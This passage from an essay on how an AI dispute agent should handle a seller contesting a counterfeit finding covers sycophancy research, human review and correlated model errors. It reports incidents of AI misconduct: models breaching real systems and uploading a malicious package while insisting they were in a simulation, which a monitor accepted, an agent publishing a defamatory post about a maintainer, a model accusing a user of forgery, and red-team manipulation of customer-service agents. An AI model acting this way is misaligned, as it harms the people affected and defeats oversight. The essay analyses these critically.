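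Neutral wording matters because models respond to how a person makes a claim. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-person claims produced more sycophancy than third-person ones. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), Dubois and colleagues found that sycophancy rises as users move from questions to statements to convictions. Ma and colleagues' models discounted evidence as the person's own claim, and restating her evidence in the third person may also stop the agent from doing this. But a summary can leave out something important, so the agent should keep her original message and let her correct the list.

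The agent then has to ask the brand and Harlow itself, much as a credit agency must reinvestigate a disputed item. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) studied sellers' appeals on a large online marketplace, where a second reviewer re-examines appeals the first rejected. They observe that the second reviewer often reverses a decision because they checked something the first did not, such as a supplier database, rather than because they reasoned better about the same documents. A model that sees only the first reviewer's evidence tends to invent the missing check, for instance asserting that the supplier's papers appear authentic.

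In Du and colleagues' offline test, a plain language model agreed with the human experts in 70.8 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to 87.5 per cent when the system had to tie each conclusion to a specific check and could ask for missing information. It reached 95.8 per cent when the system could also consult similar past cases. The experts may be wrong, so agreement with them doesn't measure accuracy. The researchers also report that the system did not wrongly reinstate anyone in live use, but that doesn't show how many honest sellers it turned away.

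Once the agent has its answers, it should compare the two accounts directly, since models caved less when they saw rival answers side by side. It can then estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. *SWAY* (2026) supports reasoning through both possibilities, fake and genuine. Asking models to consider a user's assumption and its opposite before answering reduced sycophancy to near zero in most of them. Telling them not to be sycophantic worked much less reliably and made some more sycophantic. Lee likewise found that telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect, although that test allowed only short replies.

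A fresh instance should make this comparison because models favour conclusions they can see they have already reached. Kumaran and colleagues found this with quiz answers, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found it with actions. Models often rated a risky action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a new conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in its source material. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly found that models often corrected errors in outside text but missed the same errors in their own.

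The benefit of starting afresh may be small, though. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find 150 errors planted in code, documents and scripts. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6 per cent, and repeated reviews in the original session scored 21.7 per cent. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, which is not clearly different from the fresh-session score. Song also could not verify some of the records.

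The fresh instance also needs the evidence, but not the verdict. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) removed agreed decisions from 47 software designs and asked fresh reviewers to find what was missing. Reviewers that also received the conversation behind the design found 94.8 per cent of the omissions, while those with only the design found 62.4 per cent. Here the fresh instance should get the image of the invoice, the complaints, the brand's list, Harlow's answer and the marketplace's rules. It should not get the note "counterfeit seller" or a summary written to support it. It also should not see the seller's original message at this stage, because her protest reveals what the agent concluded. The list of neutral claims can replace her message.

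Lee's results are a good reason to let the fresh instance finish its reasoning and to treat a reply that runs out of space as no decision. But longer replies aren't always better. Beigi and colleagues found that a plain instruction to think step by step made two of their three models less accurate when users challenged correct answers. Khullar and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently stop models from judging their own actions too leniently. The agent should therefore have specific questions to work through, such as whether Harlow's answer covers the same goods as the listings.

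The record should link each conclusion to the evidence and the check behind it. When Dutta and Moharir's judges reversed a decision, their new reasons often had little in common with the old ones, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that anything relevant changed. As a safeguard, the agent can compare the record's entries from before and after the dispute and keep its conclusion if none has changed. Rereading a document counts as a check, so even a bare denial can lead to a reversal if the agent finds that it misread something.

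### The same message with a genuine and a forged invoice

Suppose the seller is honest. The agent rereads her invoice and sees that the wholesaler is Harlow, not Harbour. Harlow is on the brand's list. The agent writes to the address on that list, since a forger could have put her own contact details on the invoice. Harlow confirms the invoice number and says it sold her 60 pairs, and the marketplace's records show she has sold 52. The quantity matters because a counterfeiter could buy a few genuine pairs as cover for a much larger stock of fakes.

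The fresh instance weighs these answers against the four complaints and the low price. The unauthorised wholesaler no longer counts against her. The complaints still do, but a buyer can mistake a faulty genuine pair for a fake. On the marketplace's figures, a confirmed invoice leaves about a 5 per cent chance that she sells counterfeits, so the agent withdraws the finding. It records that it misread the wholesaler's name and that Harlow confirmed the sale.

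Now suppose a counterfeiter sends the same message about a forged invoice, which the agent has also misread. The agent corrects the name and finds Harlow on the brand's list, so two of the three claims are true. An agent that stopped there would probably release the money. But Harlow replies that it never issued the invoice and has no such customer. Correcting the agent's mistake has produced stronger evidence against the seller than the agent had before.

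The two messages are identical, so an agent that relied only on their wording would treat both sellers alike and be wrong about one of them. The agent can use Harlow's reply to tell the sellers apart.

Even with that reply, the agent hasn't shown that the second seller forged anything. Someone posing as Harlow may have sold her fakes with false papers. The agent should keep the finding about the headphones, tell her what Harlow said, and ask how she paid. If Harlow never answers, the agent should record the claim as untested, not false.

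### Repairing the damage after a reversal

As the Amazon seller's case suggests, a penalty can outlast the finding that led to it. The marketplace can prevent this by linking every penalty, such as a freeze, to the finding behind it, so that withdrawing the finding also ends the penalty.

After withdrawing its finding about the honest seller, the agent should release whatever it still holds of the $6,200 and restore any listings it hid. The marketplace should also cancel any penalties that followed automatically, such as a lower search ranking or a strike that counts towards closing her account. If the agent can't undo something, it should pass the task to someone who can. Whether the marketplace owes her compensation for the delay depends on its terms and the law, but the agent can at least give her a statement of the amounts and dates so she can make a claim.

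To correct the record, the agent should remove the label from the part of the file that staff and other programs use for decisions, enter the correct wholesaler there, and keep the history in a restricted log. If the agent erases every trace of the case, another program may misread the same invoice next month and freeze her account again. Staff may also overlook a correction if it is only a note attached to an accusation they can still see, and remember the accusation instead. The log should say that the agent withdrew the finding and why, but not that the marketplace proved every pair genuine, because a confirmed invoice doesn't establish that.

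Other people may also have heard the accusation. The agent may have sent the case to the human reviewers, and the marketplace may have told the four buyers, the brand, a payment company or the police. The agent should tell each of them plainly which accusation the marketplace has withdrawn, which it can do only if it kept a list of recipients from the start. Some will have acted on the accusation. If the payment company raised the seller's fraud score, for example, the marketplace should ask it to reconsider the score and confirm that it has done so. Any copies of the label in other programs, and any later decisions that relied on it, also need correcting.

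The marketplace should tell the seller in one message that the agent misread her invoice, what it has restored, who else it has told and what remains to be done. She can then point out anyone the marketplace missed, such as a buyer who has repeated the accusation in a public review.

The agent may need to reopen the case if new evidence appears, such as a laboratory report finding that a pair she sold was fake. But it should not freeze her account again on the basis of the same four complaints alone. Otherwise she would have to win the same dispute every time a program reread her file.

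## Holding firm without being stubborn or vindictive

Suppose the agent has corrected the wholesaler's name from Harbour to Harlow, and Harlow has replied that it can find no customer with the seller's name. The agent keeps its finding against her. Whether it is holding firm or being stubborn depends on what it did before it refused her, not on whether the headphones turn out to be fake, since a stubborn agent will sometimes be right by luck.

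Before holding firm, the agent must answer each point the person disputes, tell her what would change its mind, and stop using any argument she has refuted. It is stubborn to the extent that it hasn't done these things.

An agent can pretend to answer an objection, to say what would change its mind, or to correct an error. If a seller says she has traded for six years without a complaint, repeating the four recent complaints doesn't answer her. The agent has to say how much weight it gives her record and why the other evidence outweighs it. What would change its mind must be something she could realistically obtain, such as the brand's check of her serial numbers. If no evidence could change its mind, its confidence isn't based on evidence. Once it has corrected the wholesaler's name, it can't mention the unauthorised wholesaler again, even if other evidence still supports its finding. A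 reviewer can check all this in the agent's log without knowing who is right.

### Why the agent must be able to refuse

Customers can often talk an agent into something the rules forbid. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, simulated airline customers whose requests broke the airline's policy. Customers with no particular strategy succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4o in 42.5 per cent of attempts, while those who planned their approach around the policy succeeded in 70 per cent. The planned approach worked at least once in 79 per cent of cases when customers had two attempts and in 84 per cent when they had three.

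Six months later, Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, sent 100 manipulative messages to five models across ten kinds of customer service. Adjusted for the kind of service, the success rate ranged from 6.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5 per cent against DeepSeek v3.2. GPT-5 yielded more often than the older GPT-4o, so a newer model isn't necessarily firmer. The messages again succeeded most often in the airline setting, at about 56 per cent, and least often in three settings that included second-hand marketplaces, at roughly 2 to 6 per cent. Zhang scored only each agent's first reply, so these rates leave out any effect of persistence.

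Developers have since released stronger models, so these rates are out of date, but they still show how much is at stake. In the invented marketplace, 54 guilty sellers dispute their flags. An agent that gave way to 42.5 per cent of them would release about 23 counterfeiters and cause $46,000 of harm, while one that gave way to 2 to 6 per cent would release one to three. But the customers in both tests were always wrong, so neither test measured stubbornness.

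### When the better writer wins

A seller can also win without trickery, by arguing well. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals on which the original judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty set-ups of various models, including some of the advocates, acted as judges, and each read one argument per side before deciding. The study assigned sides at random, so an advocate could win much more than half the time only by being more persuasive.

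On average, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63 to just over 90 per cent of the time. The table gives results for four of the judges. Its last two columns come from a separate trial, in which a judge first decided a case without any arguments and then read one argument for the opposite result.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed when the arguments swapped order | Changed its decision after one opposing argument | Same, with its first decision in view |
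|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano looks the firmest in the first column, but swapping the order of the arguments changed its result more than half the time. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it could hardly tell strong arguments from weak ones and decided partly at random. A marketplace that chose the agent least swayed by a good advocate might therefore choose the worst judge of the four.

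Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its decision when shown only the opposing argument, but it did so more than half the time when the argument was presented as a user's reply to that decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. Gemma did the opposite and kept answers it could see it had given, so the marketplace has to test its own model.

Some of an advocate's influence is legitimate, because a good advocate may raise a point the judge would otherwise miss. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, it beat an uninformed copy of itself in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins. But the judges also seemed to respond to things that people don't value. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, but neither of the two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments ranked them lowest. The graduates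 agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so human taste is not a reliable standard either.

If agents treat disputes the same way, two sellers with identical evidence can get opposite results because one writes better. The other may be writing in her third language, or on her phone between shifts. Writing skill should matter less when a fact can settle the dispute, since Suttle and Lillis chose questions on which experts disagree. It is likely to matter most for excuses and challenges to a rule, where the agent has little to check.

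Turning each dispute into neutral claims removes some of the advantage. The agent can also ask every seller the same questions, and have a fresh instance write the best case it can for this seller from the facts she gave. The agent should then compare that case with the marketplace's twice, switching which one it reads first. If its answer changes with the order, it hasn't settled the dispute and shouldn't present her with a firm conclusion.

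The marketplace can measure the remaining unfairness by rewriting old disputes. It would write a polished and a clumsy version of each dispute, keeping the facts the same, and count how often the agent decides the two versions differently.

### How firmness goes wrong

Expecting guilt can make an investigator press hardest on innocent people. In *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room* (2003), Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky had students question suspects in a mock theft, some of whom were innocent. The researchers led some students to expect that most suspects were guilty and others that most were innocent. The students who expected guilt asked more questions that presumed it and pushed harder for a confession, especially when the suspect was innocent. People who later listened to recordings thought the suspects questioned by these students sounded more defensive.

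The interrogators may have mistaken truthful denials for resistance and responded with more pressure. The pressure then made the suspects sound guiltier. An agent could do the same to the seller by answering each denial with a sterner notice and then treating her exasperation as evidence against her.

Institutions can also build stubbornness into their rules. From 1999, the UK Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, that sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, disputed the figures, but the Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many of them. More than 900 were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The sub-postmasters could rarely produce that evidence because the Post Office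 and Fujitsu held the system's records.

The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024 but left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change it.

Presuming that a system worked properly lets an organisation refuse every dispute without examining any. The marketplace would be doing this if its agent told the seller that the system had flagged her and that she must prove it wrong. She can't inspect the agent, so the marketplace has to show that the agent worked properly in her case. The marketplace should also look at disputes together, because many complaints of the same impossible shortfall point to a fault.

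A model can also explain away evidence that it has gone wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

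In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly asserting that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate instances of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the history, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When Anthropic reran the incident with clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

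Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway. The company had the same name as the fictional target in the exercise, so the model assumed the company was in scope and almost never questioned that assumption. An agent that has confused Harlow with Harbour could continue just as confidently.

These models were attacking computers, not answering someone who said they had misjudged her. Anthropic also reports that biased reasoning has become less common in its newer models. But an agent that has already frozen someone's money also has an action to justify. The marketplace can use Anthropic's check by showing a fresh instance one piece of evidence, such as Harlow's reply, without the rest of the case. If the fresh instance reads it very differently, the agent has probably misread it to fit its conclusion. Reviewing the agent's own reasoning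 is a poor substitute for this check, because an automated monitor also accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

An episode from November 2025 is closer to a dispute. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, was trying Google's Gemini 3 and had forgotten to switch on its search tool. By his account, the model would not accept that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, it accused him of faking them and pointed out supposed signs of forgery. Once he turned on the search tool and the model used it to check, it accepted the date and apologised.

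Gemini had some reason to be cautious, since Karpathy controlled everything he showed it. But it wrongly treated its inability to check as evidence that he was lying. It should have told him that it couldn't verify the date and asked for a way to do so. Likewise, if the marketplace's agent can't reach Harlow, it should tell the seller that it can't verify her invoice, not that she forged it.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

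In February 2026, an agent went from defending its position to attacking the person who had refused it. The dispute was over matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and people download it about 130 million times a month. One volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, had found a way to make the library slightly faster. He measured the improvement and wrote up the change as a task for beginners, which took longer than making the change himself.

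An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code for the task. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Matplotlib required that any new code involve a human who understood the changes, so Shambaugh closed the request.

The agent responded on the closed request with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026). The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and claimed he was protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him, ignored context and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Fight back".

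Shambaugh replied calmly. He explained that the maintainers consider more than speed and reserve some tasks for bringing new programmers into the community. He said people and agents were still working out how to deal with each other, and offered the agent patience in the hope of getting some in return. The agent apologised in the discussion and in another blog post. It began the post, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, by admitting that it had "crossed a line". The agent then continued submitting code to other projects.

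The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone. The apology didn't undo the damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh never wrote. It took the article down and admitted that AI had made up the quotations.

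The agent's operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to free software. He said he gave the agent very little guidance, often only "Respond how you want", and had neither asked for the attack nor read it before it appeared. He also said that when the agent told him about the negative reactions, he replied that it should act more professionally. He apologised to Shambaugh but didn't explain why he had let the agent run for six more days. His story can't be confirmed, though Shambaugh finds it believable that the agent acted on its own.

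The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included instructions for the agent to have strong opinions and not let humans or other AIs intimidate it, along with the lines "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" The Decoder notes that the file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

Here the roles from the seller's case are reversed, with a person making the decision and the agent disputing it. The agent was entitled to ask Shambaugh to judge the code on its speed, or to argue that the rule about human involvement was unfair. Instead it made a new finding, that he was prejudiced, with little evidence except his refusal, and punished him for it in public.

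"Don't stand down" is a bad instruction because it covers how the agent should behave if it is right but not how to find out whether it is. A marketplace that wants a firm agent should tell it to answer each point, say what would change its mind and drop refuted arguments. The marketplace should also tell the agent that it is not allowed to publish anything about the people it deals with.

### Why the agent must never punish a dispute

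The same rule should apply when the agent has made the decision and the other person objects. The agent must never punish her for disputing the finding or treat the dispute as a further offence. Even an operator that cares only about catching counterfeiters has reason to adopt this rule.

In the invented marketplace, about 75 sellers dispute their flags and have no invoice that a supplier will confirm. Of these, 24 are honest. If the marketplace penalised every failed dispute, about a third of the penalties would fall on honest sellers it had already wronged.

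A penalty would also make the agent's evidence less reliable. Suppose fear of it silenced half of the honest sellers who now dispute, while professional counterfeiters, who have less to lose, kept disputing as before. Confirmed invoices would then clear 28 honest sellers instead of 55. The silent group would grow from 20 honest and 36 guilty sellers to 59 honest and 36 guilty. An agent using the old figures would still treat silence as a sign of guilt when it had become a sign of innocence.

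The seller's denial is also not a second offence for the agent to punish. If the denial is true, she has done nothing wrong. If it is false, the marketplace already penalizes selling counterfeits, and an agent that adds a penalty for the denial is in effect punishing her for contradicting the agent.

An agent is more likely to retaliate quietly, through an entry in a database, than by publishing an angry blog post. It might raise a seller's fraud score because she complained, move her to the back of the queue, write "uncooperative" in her file, or search her old listings for something else to accuse her of. Any step against her is retaliation if the agent wouldn't take it against a seller with the same evidence in her file who had never objected, so the agent should check this before it acts.

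The rule doesn't protect everything a person does during a dispute. Forging an invoice is a separate wrong, and the marketplace may punish it if it has evidence of the forgery and has let her respond. Being unable to confirm an invoice is not evidence that it was forged. The marketplace may also limit how often the agent re-examines the same claim, because declining to repeat a check doesn't take away anything she already had.

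### A fifth message, a threat and a new fact

The seller whom Harlow couldn't find in its records has written to the agent four times. According to the marketplace's figures, about 68 per cent of sellers who dispute without a confirmed invoice are guilty. The agent has released her camera income and kept the rest frozen. It has told her what Harlow said, and that it would change its mind if Harlow confirmed her invoice or the brand verified her serial numbers.

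Her fifth message reads, "How many times do I have to tell you? They're real." The agent compares it with the list of claims it has already examined and finds nothing new. It shouldn't re-examine the whole case, because that would give it another chance to give in without any new information. Her insistence also shouldn't make it more confident in its conclusion.

The agent replies in a few sentences that it has read her message, that the finding stands for the reasons it gave, and that the same two things would still change its mind. It doesn't ignore her or restate the accusation more harshly. It also checks whether it has done its own part. If the brand hasn't answered its question about the serial numbers, the agent should follow up with the brand and tell her it has done so.

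She writes again: "Release my money by Friday or I'm calling a lawyer and telling every seller on the forum." She is entitled to do both. The agent shouldn't release the money because of these threats, since that would reward whoever is most willing to threaten, much as the agent may already reward whoever writes best. It also shouldn't retaliate by extending the freeze or marking her as hostile. It should tell her where to send legal letters and when the freeze will end if the marketplace hasn't finished its checks.

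A threat to hurt an employee would be different. The agent should pass it to a person immediately, and the marketplace might call the police. But an honest seller who has lost her income could also make such a threat, so it would be almost no evidence about the headphones. The agent should continue its enquiry into them as before.

Her seventh message is mostly insults, but in it she also explains that Harlow can't find her because she bought the stock as Larch Audio, the company she ran before she opened the shop. A filter for abusive messages would have deleted the most useful thing she has said. A marketplace may let its agent end an abusive chat, but it still has to read what she sent and leave her some way to submit evidence.

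After reading the message, the agent needs to check whether Harlow sold these headphones to Larch Audio and whether Larch Audio was her company. It needs both answers because a counterfeiter could name one of Harlow's real customers. It can ask Harlow about the sale and look up who owned Larch Audio in the company register. Since this is a new ground for dispute, the agent also applies the rule for pausing again, factoring in how long these checks will take.

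The agent responds to the fact and ignores the insults. It tells her what it will ask Harlow and when it expects an answer. It should also admit that it could have asked at the start whether she had traded under another name, which would have spared her several days without her money.

If Harlow confirms that it sold Larch Audio 60 pairs and delivered them to the seller's address, the chance that she deals in counterfeits falls to about 5 per cent, and the agent withdraws the finding. If Harlow has never heard of Larch Audio either, the agent tells her so and keeps the finding. Either way, it records the new name, the check and the result. It leaves her insults out of the part of the file that other programs read, because the word "abusive" could count against her the next time someone complains about her headphones.

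## Who should decide when the disagreement remains

Suppose Harlow has never heard of Larch Audio either. The agent keeps its finding, the seller still says her headphones are genuine, and neither has anything left to check. The marketplace now wants to close her shop and refund her buyers with the frozen money, which would make her temporary loss permanent.

### Judging one's own case

Lawyers pair the duty to hear the other side with another maxim, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, or "nobody should be the judge in their own case". In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside an order that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had made in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham in the slightest. The Lords set it aside anyway because a court must not even appear to have a stake in the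 result.

The U.S. Supreme Court was a little more flexible in *Goldberg v. Kelly*. It allowed a welfare official who had dealt with some part of a case to decide it later, but not one who had helped make the decision under review.

An AI agent can be biased when it reviews its own conclusion, even though it owns no shares and has no pride to protect. Models favour answers they can see they have already given, and this can distort a review as much as pride would. The agent also follows the instructions of a marketplace that loses little from a wrong freeze. And if the layout of an invoice led the agent to misread it once, it may do so again. A fresh instance of the model can't see the earlier answer, but it has the same instructions and weaknesses.

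These are mainly reasons to distrust the agent when it refuses to change a finding, so it can safely have more power to reverse its findings than to uphold them. If Harlow confirms an invoice and the agent withdraws its finding, the seller needs no protection from that decision. The marketplace may worry about forged confirmations, but it can cap what the agent releases on its own and have staff check a sample of the releases.

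### Whether an AI system can be the referee

Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't and shouldn't settle challenges to their own decisions. He describes a challenge as an argument about facts and norms, in which someone needs the power to demand a justification and end the argument. Courts, politics and the press each have some of that power. In his idealised process, the AI system argues for its own output, so it would be both advocate and judge if it also resolved the dispute.

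The best reply is that much of a referee's work is clerical and needs no special authority, such as checking whether an invoice says Harlow or Harbour. An independent body could also run a different model, one that was not involved in the accusation and is not controlled by the marketplace. That model might be quicker and more accurate than a tired employee. As models improve, it will become harder to argue that they can't settle questions of fact.

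The claim that an AI shouldn't decide is easier to defend for questions about rules. Even a model that never misread a document would have no standing to decide what a marketplace's policy ought to be, and the seller could not vote it out, sue it or complain to its employer. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes how automated refereeing might work. The two sides take turns offering arguments, each of which must defeat the last, and the first side that can't do so loses. An argument might point to a factual error, a misapplied norm or a similar person who got a better result.

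Dignum and colleagues note that to automate this, an institution would have to set a strict list of the arguments and evidence it allows, and people could contest that list too. Suppose the marketplace's list allows only invoices and serial numbers. The referee then couldn't consider a seller's argument that it's unfair to punish people for using unauthorised wholesalers. The marketplace could add her argument to the list, but it would also have to tell the referee how much weight to give it, which is what she and the marketplace disagree about.

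Diakopoulos is therefore right about disputes over rules but too strict about disputes over facts, as long as the seller can appeal a refusal to a person.

### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer must be able to do more than approve the agent's work. Diakopoulos cites a 2025 argument by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman that staff can contest a system's output only if they have access to the reasons that are supposed to justify it and authority to act on those reasons. A reviewer who sees only "93 per cent likely counterfeit" has to guess whether to agree, and even one who understands the case can't correct a mistake without the authority to release the money.

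Reviewers also need to be independent. The person who reviews the seller's case should not have approved the original freeze or written the rule it was based on, and the marketplace should not rate reviewers by how often they agree with the agent. Rating them that way would give them an interest in the result, as Lord Cottenham's shares gave him.

Reviewers also need time, whatever their qualifications or powers. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

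Finally, the reviewer has to be able to talk to the person. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of cars that collect data for a city, draws on earlier work by Sarra to argue that a "human in the loop" is not enough unless that human has a real exchange with the people the decision affects. The seller doesn't need to question the software herself. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), a paper on lessons from administrative law, says it may even be inappropriate for her to do so, and that she needs enough information to challenge the decision and an effective way to appeal it.

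### When the agent builds the case

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is testing an AI agent that would prepare potential fraud cases for a person to decide. According to FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), machine-learning models already flag unusual tax returns. The new agent would then organise letters and read taxpayers' replies. Jim Clifford, an IRS official, said the agency wants it to "review the response, summarize it, build a case" and hand that case to an employee who is ready to decide. He said people would always make the judgements, and he gave no date for using the tool beyond the pilot.

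The arrangement could save a lot of clerical work, and an employee with a well-organised file may decide better than one with a heap of letters. But it gives the agent control over what the employee knows. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the IRS is holding a woman's tax return for an identity check. To prove her new address, she sends in her lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The agent summarises these as "address documents provided", and the employee reads the summary and keeps the hold. She then receives a notice that her reply did not resolve the concern, and she can't tell whether anyone saw her employer's letter.

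Clifford's account leaves open whether employees will get the taxpayer's original pages, and whether the IRS will keep the summaries so that someone can check them for omissions. If employees see only the summary, they could be independent, careful and free to overrule the agent, and still confirm its mistake because they never saw the page that disproved it.

The marketplace should therefore decide what goes to its reviewers instead of leaving the choice to the agent.

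| What the escalation file should contain | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every message and attachment from the seller, in her own words | The summary drops the page that matters |
| The evidence itself, such as the invoice image and the complaints | The reviewer inherits the agent's misreading |
| Each ground for the finding, and whether it would be enough alone | The reviewer can't tell whether her answer to one ground settles the case |
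| The checks the agent made, those that got no reply and those it never tried | The reviewer takes Harlow's silence for a denial |
| The strongest case for the seller | The reviewer reads only the accuser's side |
| The rule the agent applied, and any objection to it | An objection to the rule looks like a bare denial |
| What the action is costing her, and when any pause ends | An urgent case waits behind trivial ones |
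| The agent's instructions, model version and original summary | Nobody can later find out what the agent left out |

A complete file takes longer to read, which makes it harder to decide quickly. The agent can help by linking every sentence of its summary to the page it came from and listing any pages it did not use. It should also show the seller the part of the summary that describes her reply, and give her a day to correct it. In the IRS example, the woman would have noticed at once that the summary didn't mention her employer.

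Reviewers should be able to make their own enquiries too. Du, Li and Huang studied marketplace appeals and found that second reviewers often reversed a decision because they had checked something new. A reviewer who phones Harlow might learn that it moved to a new records system two years ago and that the agent's enquiry covered only the new system.

### How well people correct machines

People often defer to a machine's suggestion even when their training should enable them to see that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct rating only 20 per cent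 of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

Seeing the scan itself was not enough to keep the radiologists from anchoring on the suggested rating. Their experience helped, but more than half the time it was not enough either.

People do better in some real workplaces. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made the software show staff wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's account and other records about the family, which may explain why they noticed the errors. A reviewer who gets only the agent's summary has nothing to check it against.

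The order in which reviewers see the evidence and the agent's decision may also matter. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before they could rely on an AI's advice, for instance by having them decide before seeing it. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding an explanation did, although people liked them less. The marketplace could show reviewers the seller's messages and the evidence, and ask for a provisional decision before revealing the agent's.

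Staff also took part in many of Michigan's false fraud findings, so involving a person does little to guarantee a correct decision. The marketplace can test whether its own reviewers do better by slipping old cases with known answers into their queue, including some in which the agent was confident but wrong, and counting how many of the agent's errors they catch.

### A second model as the reviewer

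A second model costs far less than a person and doesn't get bored, but it adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models picking among them at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers differed.

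Suppose the agent and a second model are each wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 4 per cent of cases and both right in 64 per cent, so when they agreed they would be right 94 per cent of the time. If the second model also made half of the agent's mistakes, both would be wrong in 10 per cent of cases and both right in 70 per cent. When they agreed, they would then be right only 87.5 per cent of the time, which is not much better than the agent's 80 per cent alone.

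Adding more models may not help if they all read the same flawed material. Newsroom America (2026) carries a report that nine AI systems read other AI systems' reviews of a research paper and unanimously recommended accepting it, although a conference had rejected it. The conference may have been wrong, but the nine recommendations were not independent because they were based on the same reviews.

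Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. In the example with shared mistakes, the two models disagree in 20 per cent of cases, and the agent is wrong in half of those. A marketplace can therefore use a second model to pick out cases for a person to review, but it shouldn't treat the second model's agreement as the review the seller asked for.

### What appeal statistics can and can't show

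As the Medicare appeals showed, neither the number of people who appeal nor the number of appeals that succeed gives the share of all decisions that are wrong. Operators often defend their decisions by citing how few people appeal, and critics attack them by citing how many appeals succeed.

KFF counted nearly 53 million requests for advance approval to Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. Insurers denied 4.1 million of them. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, about 470,000, and left some 3.6 million unappealed. Insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed, about 380,000.

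Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every successful appeal reveals a mistake, the error rate for all denials is:

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

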